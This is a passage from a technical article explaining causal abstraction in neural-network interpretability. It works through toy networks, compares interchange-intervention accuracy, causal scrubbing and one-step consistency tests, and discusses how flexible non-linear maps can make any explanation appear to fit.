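- $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3=A_4$, and 0 otherwise.
- $C$, the answer, is 1 (yes) if $B_1=B_2$, and 0 (no) otherwise.

The network has 13 variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and an output. The first hidden layer computes

$$H_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad H_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad H_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad H_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

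At most one of $H_1$ and $H_2$ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair. Call it $a=|x_1-x_2|$, and let $b=|x_3-x_4|$ be the difference within the second pair. The second hidden layer then computes

$$K_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad K_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad K_3=a,\quad K_4=b,$$

and the output is

$$Y=\mathrm{ReLU}(K_1+K_2-0.99K_3-0.99K_4)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b|-0.99(a+b)\big).$$

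The network answers yes if Y is zero and no if Y is positive. At least one version of the paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only with −0.99. With a plus sign, two mismatched pairs would give 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 and the wrong answer. The journal paper's formula for the larger, 34-neuron version of the network has the minus sign.

The alignment assigns one input neuron to each $A$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ to $B_1$, $H_3$ and $H_4$ to $B_2$, and $Y$ to $C$. It assigns $K_1$ to $K_4$ to no high-level variable, so the explanation omits the entire second hidden layer. The map for each $B$ gives 1 if its two neurons have equal activations and 0 otherwise. This map makes the explanation general because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 0, so the high-level model doesn't record which activation was larger.

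Three inputs cover the main cases:

| Input | First hidden layer | Omitted layer | Sum before the final ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0): same, same | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1): different, different | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1): different, same | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

All three answers are correct. An interchange intervention with base input (1, 0, 1, 1) and source input (1, 1, 0, 1) can test whether the first hidden layer also plays the role of $B_1$ and $B_2$. The first pair differs in the base and the second pair differs in the source, so the network outputs no for both. On the source input, $H_3$ and $H_4$ are (0, 1). Copying these values into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 1). The second layer then computes (0, 0, 1, 1), Y falls to 0,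 and the output becomes yes.

The high-level model predicts the same change, because the intervention sets $B_2$ to "different" and $B_1$ is already "different", so $C$ becomes yes. Nothing in the high-level model corresponds to the omitted layer, but the experiment depends on that layer because the copied values reach the output only through $K_1$ to $K_4$. The high-level function for $C$ in effect summarises both the omitted layer and the output neuron.

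Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers had earlier found no direct match between groups of neurons and the variables of the high-level model in a network trained on this task, and that they found a match only after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a hidden layer.

### How far the example extends

The high-level model has only 0 and 1 as inputs, but the network accepts any real numbers. Equality is also defined for real numbers, so one can ask whether the same explanation holds for them.

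It does if at least one pair matches. If both match, Y is 0. If only the first pair differs, Y is $a-0.99a=0.01a$, which is positive, so the answer is correctly no. The trouble comes when both pairs differ. The answer should then be yes, which requires the sum inside the ReLU to be zero or less. If $a$ is the larger difference, this means

$$a-b\le 0.99(a+b),\quad\text{or}\quad 0.01a\le 1.99b,\quad\text{or}\quad b\ge\frac{a}{199}.$$

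The network is therefore wrong whenever both differences are nonzero and one is less than 1/199 of the other. For example, on (0, 200, 0, 1), the sum is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network incorrectly outputs no. On (0, 198, 0, 1), the sum is −0.01 and the output is correct.

Changing the weights can lower this limit but can't remove it. If the last two weights are $-(1-\varepsilon)$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, the smaller difference must be at least $\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)$ of the larger. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the limit from 1/199 to 1/1,999. At $\varepsilon=0$, a single mismatched pair gives $a-a=0$, and the network outputs yes for every input.

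The error comes from generality rather than omission. Substituting the second layer's functions into the output gives $|a-b|-0.99(a+b)$, which is correct for every real input. But the abstraction translates differences of 200 and 1 as the same value, "different", even though the output depends on their sizes. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, every nonzero difference is 1, so treating them alike is safe.

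Some sets of inputs could hide the problem. Suppose the two differences within each input are always similar in size, as in (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 300, 0, 300). The network answers both correctly. But copying $H_1$ and $H_2$ from the second run into the first combines a difference of 300 with a difference of 1. The sum is then 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, so the network answers no, although the high-level model predicts yes. An interchange intervention can thus reveal an error that the network never makes when it runs on these inputs without intervention.

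Even with inputs of 0 and 1, the map for $B_1$ needs a restriction. The map checks whether the two activations are equal, which it can do for any pair of numbers, including (3, 3), which the network never produces because one of $H_1$ and $H_2$ is always zero. If an experimenter sets both neurons to 3 on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the activations are equal, so $B_1$ is "same" and the high-level model predicts yes. But in the network, the two activations add up to 6, as if the pair differed by 6, and Y becomes 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, which means no.

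The solution is to leave the map undefined for values that no input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction, as they use it, concerns interventions limited by what actually happens in the network on its inputs, whereas Beckers and Halpern required maps that cover every value. Leaving values undefined limits the account to certain interventions, but it is neither an omission nor a generalization, because $H_1$ and $H_2$ remain in the account and keep their translation.

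The 34-neuron version allows few enough inputs and interventions for an exhaustive check. There are three shapes, which give 81 possible inputs, and the maps for the hidden neurons cover only activations that some input produces. The journal paper counts 81² = 6,561 input combinations for interchange interventions with one source and 81³ = 531,441 for those with two. Its companion code confirms that the network and the high-level model agree on all of them. Few explanations of neural networks have been tested so completely, but the result covers only three shapes with fixed numerical codes, which are far enough apart for the network to detect when a pair differs.

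### Does omitting a neuron mean that it doesn't matter?

Suppose someone sets $K_1$ to 5 while the 13-variable network is running on (1, 0, 0, 1). The sum becomes 5 − 1.98 = 3.02, and the answer changes from yes to no. Nothing in the high-level model corresponds to this change. Whether it refutes the explanation depends on the definition of $\omega$.

Under the journal paper's definition, $\omega$ translates only interventions that set the whole group belonging to one or more high-level variables, and the definition explicitly excludes the leftover group. Setting $K_1$ therefore has no translation, and the equation doesn't apply to it. The abstraction leaves out what would happen if someone intervened on the second layer.

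One could instead consider every low-level intervention, and translate each one by ignoring its effects on neurons outside the groups. "Set $K_1$ to 5" then becomes "do nothing". The high-level model still outputs yes but the network outputs no, so the abstraction fails. Under this definition, omitting a neuron implies that intervening on it would make no difference.

The preprint by Geiger and colleagues leads to the second definition, at least when the alignment maps cover every value. It translates a low-level intervention according to which high-level states remain possible once the intervention has fixed its variables. Fixing an omitted neuron leaves every high-level state possible, so the translation is again "do nothing". The preprint also compares omission to what philosophers call insensitivity, where a cause has its effect whatever the background conditions, and says that its definition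 "essentially guarantees perfect insensitivity".

Taken literally, that definition rules out omitting $Y_3$ in the preprint's own example, a model that finds the larger of two numbers. Setting $Y_3$ to 5 on the input (7, 4) changes the model's output to ½(3 + 0 + 5) = 4, but the version without $Y_3$ still gives 7. The journal version changes the definition of $\omega$ and drops the remark about insensitivity, so omitting a neuron no longer implies a claim about it.

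It is usually far too strong to read an omission as a claim that no intervention on the omitted variables could change the output. In the 13-variable network, the inputs can affect the output only through the second hidden layer. If no intervention on that layer could change the output, the network would give the same output for every input. The same is true of any network in which all information passes through every layer, so on this reading a high-level model could omit a whole layer only if the output were constant.

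Under the journal paper's definition, omitting a variable is not the extreme case of generality, because it differs from keeping the variable with only one possible value. Suppose that the high-level model gains a variable $D$ for the second hidden layer, and that every state of the layer translates to the single value "anything". The layer now has its own variable, so interventions on it have a translation. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the layer holds (1, 0, 1, 0). Copying this state into the run on (1, 0, 0, 1) changes the network's answer from yes to no. The high-level model still predicts yes because $D$ can't change, so the abstraction fails. If $D$ is omitted instead, the abstraction holds.

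Interventions on other neurons can still reveal the effect of an omitted neuron, because the omitted neuron keeps running during the experiment. In the version of the adding network where L1 and L2 each hold half of z, suppose a researcher assigns L1 to the variable W, doubles its activation to get W's value, and omits L2. On the input (4, 5, 6), L1 holds 3, so W = 6. Copying that 3 into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, but the two-stage model predicts 4 + 6 = 10. The results differ because L2, which nobody intervened on, still holds 2.5, half of the z in (1, 3, 5).

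If the researcher also drops W and claims only that the output is P + z, the mismatch disappears, because interventions on P alone can't reveal which neurons carry z. Dropping a variable from a high-level model can thus make a false explanation true by removing the interventions that would have refuted it. The new explanation claims less, and a critic can fairly ask what the researcher learned about how the network handles z.

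An abstraction that silently omits a part still depends on that part, which is much like a black box in Strevens's frameworking, to work normally. The high-level function for $C$ holds for the 13-variable network only if $K_1$ to $K_4$ work normally, although the formal definition doesn't require the researcher to say what they normally compute.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, suggest why omission is more natural in constructive abstraction. They distinguish definitions that translate particular low-level interventions upwards from definitions that start with the high-level variables and translate downwards. Authors usually present causal abstraction in the first way, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the second is more fundamental for many of the common definitions, including constructive abstraction. Working downwards, one chooses high-level variables, finds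 the neurons that belong to them, and checks that interventions at both levels have matching effects. No high-level variable leads to $K_1$, so one never has to decide how to treat it.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which matches functions as well as variables. Each function in the high-level model must correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level functions that performs the same computation. For the 13-variable network, the natural counterpart of the function for $C$ would be the four neurons of the second hidden layer together with the output neuron. The layer would still have no variable of its own, but the explanation would include its role in computing $C$. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet this standard.

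## What do the standard tests check, and what can they miss?

A causal abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to agree on every high-level variable, under every intervention that has a translation. For the toy networks above, researchers can write down the alignment maps and check this by hand. In a language model, nobody knows in advance how a group of activations encodes the value of a variable, so researchers use tests that check less. Erik, who devised one such test, and his co-authors compare three of them in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They show that each test can accept an explanation that another would reject.

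### Interchange-intervention accuracy

The test that Geiger's group developed requires a network, a high-level model, an assignment of neurons to variables, and a translation of the inputs and outputs. It doesn't require alignment maps for the intermediate variables. In each trial, the experimenter performs the same interchange intervention on both models, using one or more source inputs, and compares their outputs.

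Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the outputs match:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Out}(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)))=\mathrm{Out}(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws interventions, Out selects the output, and $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

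The score depends heavily on $\mathbb{P}$. Suppose we test the false claim that L3 holds x + y in the adding network where L3 holds x alone and L1 holds y + z. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) give four possible pairs of base and source. In two pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so copying changes nothing and the outputs match. In the other two, the network outputs 12 both times, while the two-stage model predicts 14 and 10. The IIA is therefore 50%, although no neuron holds x + y. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source were always the same, IIA would measure only whether the two models give the same outputs without intervention.

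Yes-or-no tasks also raise the score. Two unrelated systems that each answer yes half the time will agree on about half of all trials, so an IIA of 50% on such a task may be no evidence.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a test called causal scrubbing. It intervenes only on the network, and the high-level model serves to determine which changes should make no difference. The procedure is roughly this:

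1. Split the network into separate paths, by copying every component that lies on more than one path from input to output.
2. Choose a base input and work out the value of each high-level variable.
3. Give each path its own randomly chosen input, on the condition that every high-level variable keeps its value. If the hypothesis leaves a component out, take that component's activation from any input at all.
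4. Compare the network's average output before and after these changes.

The hypothesis passes if the average stays the same. Suppose the hypothesis is that L3 holds x + y, L1 holds z, and L2 doesn't matter. On the base input (1, 3, 5), the experimenter can take L3's activation from (2, 2, 7), which has the same x + y, L1's from (8, 0, 5), which has the same z, and L2's from any input. If the hypothesis is true, the output is still 9. But if L1 and L2 each hold half of z, and L2's activation comes from (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 4 + 2.5 + 3 = 9.5.

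If an explanation leaves out a component, causal scrubbing takes this to mean that the component is irrelevant and tests whether it is. An interchange intervention on the partial sum alone does not test this.

But comparing averages can hide the error again. Suppose that (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) are the only inputs and are equally likely. Resampling L2 changes the output in half the runs, from 9 to 9.5 or from 15 to 14.5. The average output stays at 12, so the false hypothesis passes. Researchers usually apply causal scrubbing to the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. That reveals the error in this example, because the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.125. In a network that already makes mistakes, changes that improve some answers could still offset changes that worsen others. Erik notes that the rest of the method doesn't depend on averaging first, and that the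 other tests measure the error on each input separately.

Splitting the network into paths lets the experimenter mix more inputs. For example, suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. Without splitting, replacing both B and C stops A's original input from reaching D, so D can reflect at most two inputs. After splitting, each of the three paths from A to D can have its own input. Some false hypotheses may fail only on such mixtures. However, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

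### Checking one step at a time

Erik's own test, for what he calls locally consistent abstractions, compares intermediate values as well as outputs. It needs an explicit alignment map for every high-level variable. Researchers can train these maps, and the explanation passes if any set of maps works. Only the output map is fixed in advance, because otherwise it could send every output to the same value and leave nothing to explain.

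For each high-level variable $X$, the test checks a single step of the computation:

$$f_X(\tau(p))=\tau_X(f_{\Pi_X}(p))$$

Here $p$ is the activations that feed into the component assigned to $X$, $f_{\Pi_X}$ is the network's function for that component, and $f_X$ is the high-level function for $X$. As with an exact transformation, translating before the step must give the same value as translating after it. In the adding network, L3 = 4 and L1 = 5 lead to an output of 9, and P = 4 and W = 5 lead to T = 9.

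If this equation held exactly for all possible activations, the explanation would also be a causal abstraction. But researchers can only sample activations, usually from ordinary runs, and they have to accept small errors. Under those conditions, checking each step separately can give a different result from following an intervention's effects to the output.

### Where the tests disagree

Three faulty explanations bring out the differences:

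| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | One-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a step that never affects the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Treats everything in the network as relevant | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Names only one of two duplicate mechanisms | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

An explanation can pass some of these tests even if it includes an invented step. For example, we can add a variable Q = xy to the two-stage model of the adding network in which L2 is always zero. We assign Q to L2, and nothing in the model depends on Q. Copying L2's activation from one run to another doesn't change the network's output, and changing Q doesn't change the model's output, so the IIA is 100%. The explanation also passes causal scrubbing. But it fails the one-step test, because no map from L2 to Q can be right on every input. L2 is zero on both (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5,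 6), while Q is 3 on the first and 20 on the second.

The account of L2 is too specific because it draws distinctions that L2 doesn't make. Erik calls such inventions "hallucinated circuits". In the extreme case, if a network's output never changes, any story about its internal steps would pass a test of outputs alone. Researchers could rule out many of these stories by preferring simpler explanations, but Erik doesn't know whether that would rule out all of them.

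The hypothesis that everything matters has one variable for every component, and each variable stores all the values that feed into it. Because all information counts as relevant under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing permits no change that could affect the output. The high-level model never adds anything up, but causal scrubbing doesn't require it to produce the network's answer. The hypothesis omits nothing and generalises nothing, so it is no more useful as an explanation than the full trace of the computation. It still passes, because causal scrubbing penalises false claims of irrelevance and this hypothesis contains none. A pass therefore means little unless one also knows how much of the network the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to resample.

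Duplicate mechanisms cause the opposite problem. Suppose L2 and L3 both hold x + y, L1 holds z, and the output is ½(L2 + L3) + L1. An account that includes L3 but omits L2 passes the one-step test on ordinary runs, because L2 and L3 are always equal on those runs. But copying L3 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives ½(4 + 9) + 5 = 11.5, while the two-stage model predicts 14. Causal scrubbing also detects the omission, because it resamples L2.

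This time the possible fault is that the account omits the second copy. The account predicts every ordinary output correctly, and L2 and L3 differ only when an experimenter makes them differ. Erik says he is confused about whether the second copy is "important for the output" when the goal is to explain only what the network does on actual inputs. The omission clearly matters to someone who plans to edit L3 to change the network's answers, because the edit would have only half the expected effect.

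Small errors also affect the tests differently. Erik imagines a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, using 64-bit numbers, and a high-level model that does the same with 32-bit numbers. Rounding is a mild form of generality because it treats nearly equal numbers as the same. Each step is almost exactly right, so the error on the one-step test is small. Over a long simulation, the rounding errors grow until the final outputs are almost unrelated, and the explanation is completely wrong by the standards of IIA or causal scrubbing.

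An exact causal abstraction will pass both the interchange test and the one-step test. Erik and his co-authors believe that no other guarantee of this kind holds between the methods, although they have not written out a counterexample for every pair. He isn't convinced that requiring an explanation to pass every test is always best. Stricter tests force explanations to include more of the network, and it is unclear how much this helps them hold for new kinds of input. Some researchers also want to learn an explanation from normal inputs and raise an alarm when it stops working. A test that forces the explanation to cover the abnormal mechanism as well would prevent that alarm.

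### What was causal scrubbing meant to test?

In the comments on Erik's post, a user of causal scrubbing objects to some of this. The commenter thinks the important part of the method is its standard for which interventions should count as evidence. It chooses them so that each variable in the hypothesis still receives its usual distribution of inputs. The commenter says the rule against changing any high-level value isn't essential and remains mainly because nobody has written up an extension without it. Such an extension would have to compare the new outputs with a prediction, so the hypothesis that everything matters could no longer pass by default.

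The commenter also sees splitting paths as a way to state more precise hypotheses rather than to make the test stricter. For example, a researcher can claim that an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) matters only to one particular head in the next layer. Users of causal scrubbing often rewrite the network before testing it, for instance by dividing a head's output into several parts or expressing it as a simple function plus an error term.

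Erik mostly agrees, but replies that if researchers may rewrite the network in any way that preserves its outputs, their hypotheses no longer make precise claims about the original computation. The commenter answers that the network's layout is mainly an aid to search and reasoning, and tentatively suggests treating hypotheses as predictions about behaviour. On that view, passing the test would be evidence that a hypothesis is faithful to the network's behaviour, but concluding that the network computes its answers the way the hypothesis describes would require a further argument.

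### Why 100% IIA does not establish a causal abstraction

The invented variable Q shows that an explanation can get a perfect score and still be wrong about what a neuron holds. Geiger and colleagues describe how to build the missing alignment maps from the experiment itself. For each input, the map translates the activations of a group of neurons into the value that the high-level variable takes on that input. This works only if identical activations never have to be translated into two different values, and IIA does not check that condition.

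Geiger's group showed in 2021 that 100% IIA does imply a causal abstraction when the high-level model keeps only one intermediate variable. For example, suppose that variable's values all have different effects, and two inputs produce the same activations even though the high-level model gives the variable a different value for each. Copying those activations into another run can produce only one output, so it can't match the predictions for both values in every run. A perfect score on all interchange interventions therefore rules this case out. The argument doesn't apply to Q, because Q never affects the output. It also doesn't extend to models with several variables, where changing one can push another into a state that no input produces, and IIA records only whether the final answer is right.

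Early versions of the test also changed just one variable at a time, which let more mistakes go unnoticed. Erik and his co-authors give an example with five identical components, each of which checks whether a number lies between 5 and 10. The network answers yes if at least three of them do. In a false explanation of this network, two components check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and only the fifth checks the whole range, and the network answers yes only if at least four components do.

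Changing any one component never changes the network's answer, because the other four still agree. It never changes the model's answer either, so the IIA is 100%. Changing two at once exposes the mistake. On the number 7, copying the first two components from a run on 1 leaves the network with three yeses, so it still answers yes, but the model predicts no.

Causal scrubbing also rejects this explanation. If 1, 7 and 18 are equally likely, the network normally answers yes a third of the time. Under the false account, the experimenter may run the first two components on 18 instead of 7, because both numbers are at least 5, and the next two on 1. On the base input 7, the network then answers yes in only 11 of 16 equally likely combinations, so the overall rate falls from 16/48 to 11/48. The explanation omits nothing in this example, but it misdescribes components that it names.

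Interchange interventions also don't intervene on omitted neurons. This is a gap under the stricter reading that Erik uses, on which omitting a component implies that intervening on it makes no difference, but not under the journal definition of causal abstraction. Even for the named variables, IIA is measured only on the inputs the experimenter chose, and a sufficiently flexible alignment map can produce high IIA on an untrained network.

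### Testing the tests

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation of a trained network, so they can't tell whether a test's result is right. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using ten systems whose high-level explanations are already known. These include simulations of gas particles, explained by the gas laws; of animals, explained by the predator–prey equations; and of the transistors in the MOS 6502 processor, explained by its instructions. Another is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, which a compiler built from a known program. The team also made broken versions of each example by changing the explanation, the system or the map between them.

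They then compared more than thirty metrics, which measure how well the outputs match, how the outputs respond to changes in the input, what information the internal states contain, or whether interventions have the predicted effects. Metrics based on causal abstraction were the best at separating correct explanations from broken ones. Those metrics include IIA, but the paper's survey of methods lists neither causal scrubbing nor the one-step test.

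The team also proposes a metric of its own, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It requires complete alignment maps. In one version, the experimenter sets high-level variables to random values, sets the corresponding parts of the low-level system to match, and averages the differences that result across the high-level variables. CAE also tests omissions, by overwriting the variables that the explanation leaves out with random noise while leaving the high-level model unchanged. Six small experiments, with 100 runs each, show what this adds:

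| Fault in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the omission test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects how many prey survive | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a hidden backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives the wrong value for an intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Claims that an intermediate variable affects the output when it doesn't | Detected | Detected | Detected |
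| Is wrong only about values that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Denies that an intermediate variable affects the output when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The first two faults are omissions, and only the metric that disturbs the omitted variables detects them. In the backup-path experiment, the output is on if m is on or if exactly one of two omitted variables, a and b, is on. Normally a and b are both off, so the path doesn't affect the output until someone intervenes on them.

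The wrong intermediate value is less clearly an error. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation gives m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. The two always produce the same output, even under interchange interventions. The explanation is wrong if m must have the same value in both models, but it is a valid causal abstraction if the alignment map may multiply the system's m by 1.5, just as a neuron that stores twice a sum can still represent the sum. Méloux and colleagues fixed the map in advance, whereas the method of Geiger's group would have derived the multiplied map from the inputs and found no error.

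Two other results for IIA don't fit its definition. In the last experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation gives y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. Copying m = 7 from a run on x = 3 into a run on x = 1 changes the system's output from 5 to 11, but the explanation still predicts 5. IIA should detect this mismatch, but the study reports that it didn't. The study also reports that IIA detected errors about values that never occur, which should be impossible because an interchange intervention copies only values that some input produces. The study therefore probably used a different version of IIA, so these two results are weak evidence about the version defined above.

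The omission test would also be too strict if researchers applied it to every component without a high-level variable, since it would reject the correct explanation of the 13-variable network. Méloux and colleagues therefore let researchers declare some components "internal", which exempts them from the test. In effect, researchers must say whether they omit a component because it does nothing or because they take its normal operation for granted, a distinction that the formal definition of causal abstraction doesn't draw. But researchers can also misuse the exemption by declaring any inconvenient neuron internal.

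There is also little evidence for the omission test. Most of the ten systems have no omitted variables for it to disturb. One appendix names a logic circuit and a gene network as the only exceptions, but another states that the logic circuit has none. The evidence therefore comes largely from the first two experiments in the table, which the team built to contain the kind of fault that its own metric is meant to detect.

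For most of the systems, CAE needed only about 30 sampled interventions to distinguish a broken explanation from a correct one, but rare faults take more. The researchers compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence, and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a sequence of 15 numbers, that happens in one of every 15 random inputs on average. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the sequence length. By the same reasoning, finding an error that occurs in one case in a million would take on the order of a million interventions, unless the experimenter already knew where to look.

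## Can a flexible enough mapping make any explanation fit?

In the toy networks, each high-level variable had its own neurons. Trained networks rarely separate information this way, so researchers usually apply a mapping to the activations before looking for variables in them. This makes matches easier to find, but a flexible enough mapping can produce a match that is due more to the mapping than to the network.

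### Reading variables from mixtures of neurons

Suppose an adding network stores the partial sum P and the third number W as two mixtures:

L3 = 0.8P − 0.6W,  L1 = 0.6P + 0.8W.

The network's output is 0.2L3 + 1.4L1, which always equals P + W. To keep the example simple, these neurons have no ReLU. On the input (1, 3, 5), L3 is 0.2 and L1 is 6.4. On (4, 5, 6), they are 3.6 and 10.2. Copying L3 from the second run into the first gives an output of 9.68, and copying L1 instead gives 14.32. The two-stage model predicts 14 when P is swapped in the same way, so neither neuron plays the role of P.

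Rotating the coordinates undoes the mixing, since P = 0.8L3 + 0.6L1 and W = 0.8L1 − 0.6L3. An experimenter can set P to 9, keep W at 5, and rotate back. That gives L3 = 4.2 and L1 = 9.4, and the network outputs 14.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, learns one by trial and error:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many of its new coordinates each high-level variable gets.
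2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. After many rounds, the researchers measure IIA on pairs of inputs they did not use for training. Geiger's group used this method to find the rotation that gave their match for the same-or-different task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the search, like IIA, scores a match only by the network's outputs.

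### Which re-descriptions are allowed?

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, call an invertible re-description of this kind a translation. A high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if some translation turns the network into a model that the high-level model constructively abstracts, meaning that each high-level variable again has its own group of low-level ones. The definition depends on the class $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed translations, which might contain only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or all invertible functions. Enlarging $\mathcal{C}$ may let more explanations pass and never rules out any that already did.

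Each choice of $\mathcal{C}$ reflects an assumption about how networks store information. Allowing no translation assumes that individual neurons are the natural units. Allowing only linear translations assumes, as most research on language models does, that variables lie along directions in the space of activations. Known exceptions include some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and store the items at different orders of magnitude, like the layers of an onion. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong. If Sutter and colleagues are right, a search limited to rotations will miss some real variables.

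But even a linear translation can make a false explanation fit. In an earlier example, L3 held x, L1 held y + z, and an interchange intervention refuted the two-stage model. Now let L2 hold y, with a weight of zero on its connection to the output. The network still adds L3 and L1 and ignores L2. Consider this translation:

P = L3 + L2,  W = L1 − L2,  R = L2.

The mapping is invertible, because L3 = P − R and L1 = W + R. On the input (1, 3, 5), the neurons L3, L2 and L1 hold 1, 3 and 8, so P = 4, W = 5 and R = 3. On the input (4, 5, 6), P = 9. Setting P to 9 in the first run changes L3 to 9 − 3 = 6, and the network outputs 6 + 8 = 14, as the two-stage model predicts. The model also passes every other interchange test, because the output is always P + W.

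But the explanation attributes to the network an addition that only the researcher's map performs. The map adds x to y when it reads P, and subtracts y again when it writes the new value back.

After a translation, an account can also omit a coordinate while still depending on the neuron it represents, so readers can't tell which neurons an explanation leaves out by counting the omitted coordinates. In this network, L2 has no effect on the output, so a good account could leave it out. The two-stage account has no variable for R, which is just L2 renamed, but it still depends on L2 because the map uses L2 to calculate both P and W.

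### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues prove that the problem becomes general once $\mathcal{C}$ includes every invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some set of activations in that layer would lead to that output.
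4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the right answers for the task is an abstraction-under-translation of the network, provided one tests it only with values from actual runs, including runs that already contain an intervention. The algorithm has to give the right answers because the network does.

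The proof builds the translation one layer at a time. A list of inputs, even an endless one, produces only a list of activation patterns, and there are too many real numbers to list. The translation can therefore give each pattern its own value on every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole pattern. Since different inputs produce different patterns, the coordinate assigned to P identifies x, y and z, and one can compute x + y from it even if the network never computes that sum.

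An interchange intervention then combines coordinates from different runs. Suppose the coordinate for P comes from (4, 5, 6) and the rest come from (1, 3, 5). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the proof can freely define how it translates back into activations. Together, the coordinates give P = 9 and z = 5, so the output should be 14. The proof therefore translates them into an unused set of activations from which the rest of the network outputs 14. Assumption 3 guarantees that such a set exists. Because small changes in activations have small effects, there is a whole region of such sets around it, so there are always unused ones left.

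In effect, the translation is an enormous lookup table. It computes the high-level model's output and puts the network into a state that produces the same output. The high-level model omits the leftover coordinates, but the proof depends on them because they carry the information about the base input that the table needs.

The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could find it from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work on new inputs. The construction also needs exact real numbers. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a single coordinate on an actual computer could not distinguish a million sentences. Assumption 2 fails for the hand-built 13-variable network, whose first hidden layer is all zeros for both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). However, the paper proves that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly keep all inputs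 distinct, again assuming exact numbers.

### What happened when researchers trained such maps

The same team repeated the alignment search with more flexible maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. Their non-linear maps were neural networks designed to be reversible.

They first used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the same-or-different task. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments, which might suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the class of maps.

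The team then trained maps on networks whose weights were still random. IIA still exceeded 80%, while chance alone can give about 50%.

The second task used Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four sizes tested, only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps aligned the high-level model with all four, and for models with random weights they reached an IIA of 100%.

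These random models fail assumption 5, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The algorithm cannot be an exact abstraction of a model that gets the answers wrong, because copying a value from an input into a run on that same input changes nothing and leaves the output wrong. The trained map therefore scored perfectly on the sampled interventions even though no exact abstraction exists. The untrained model had no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one.

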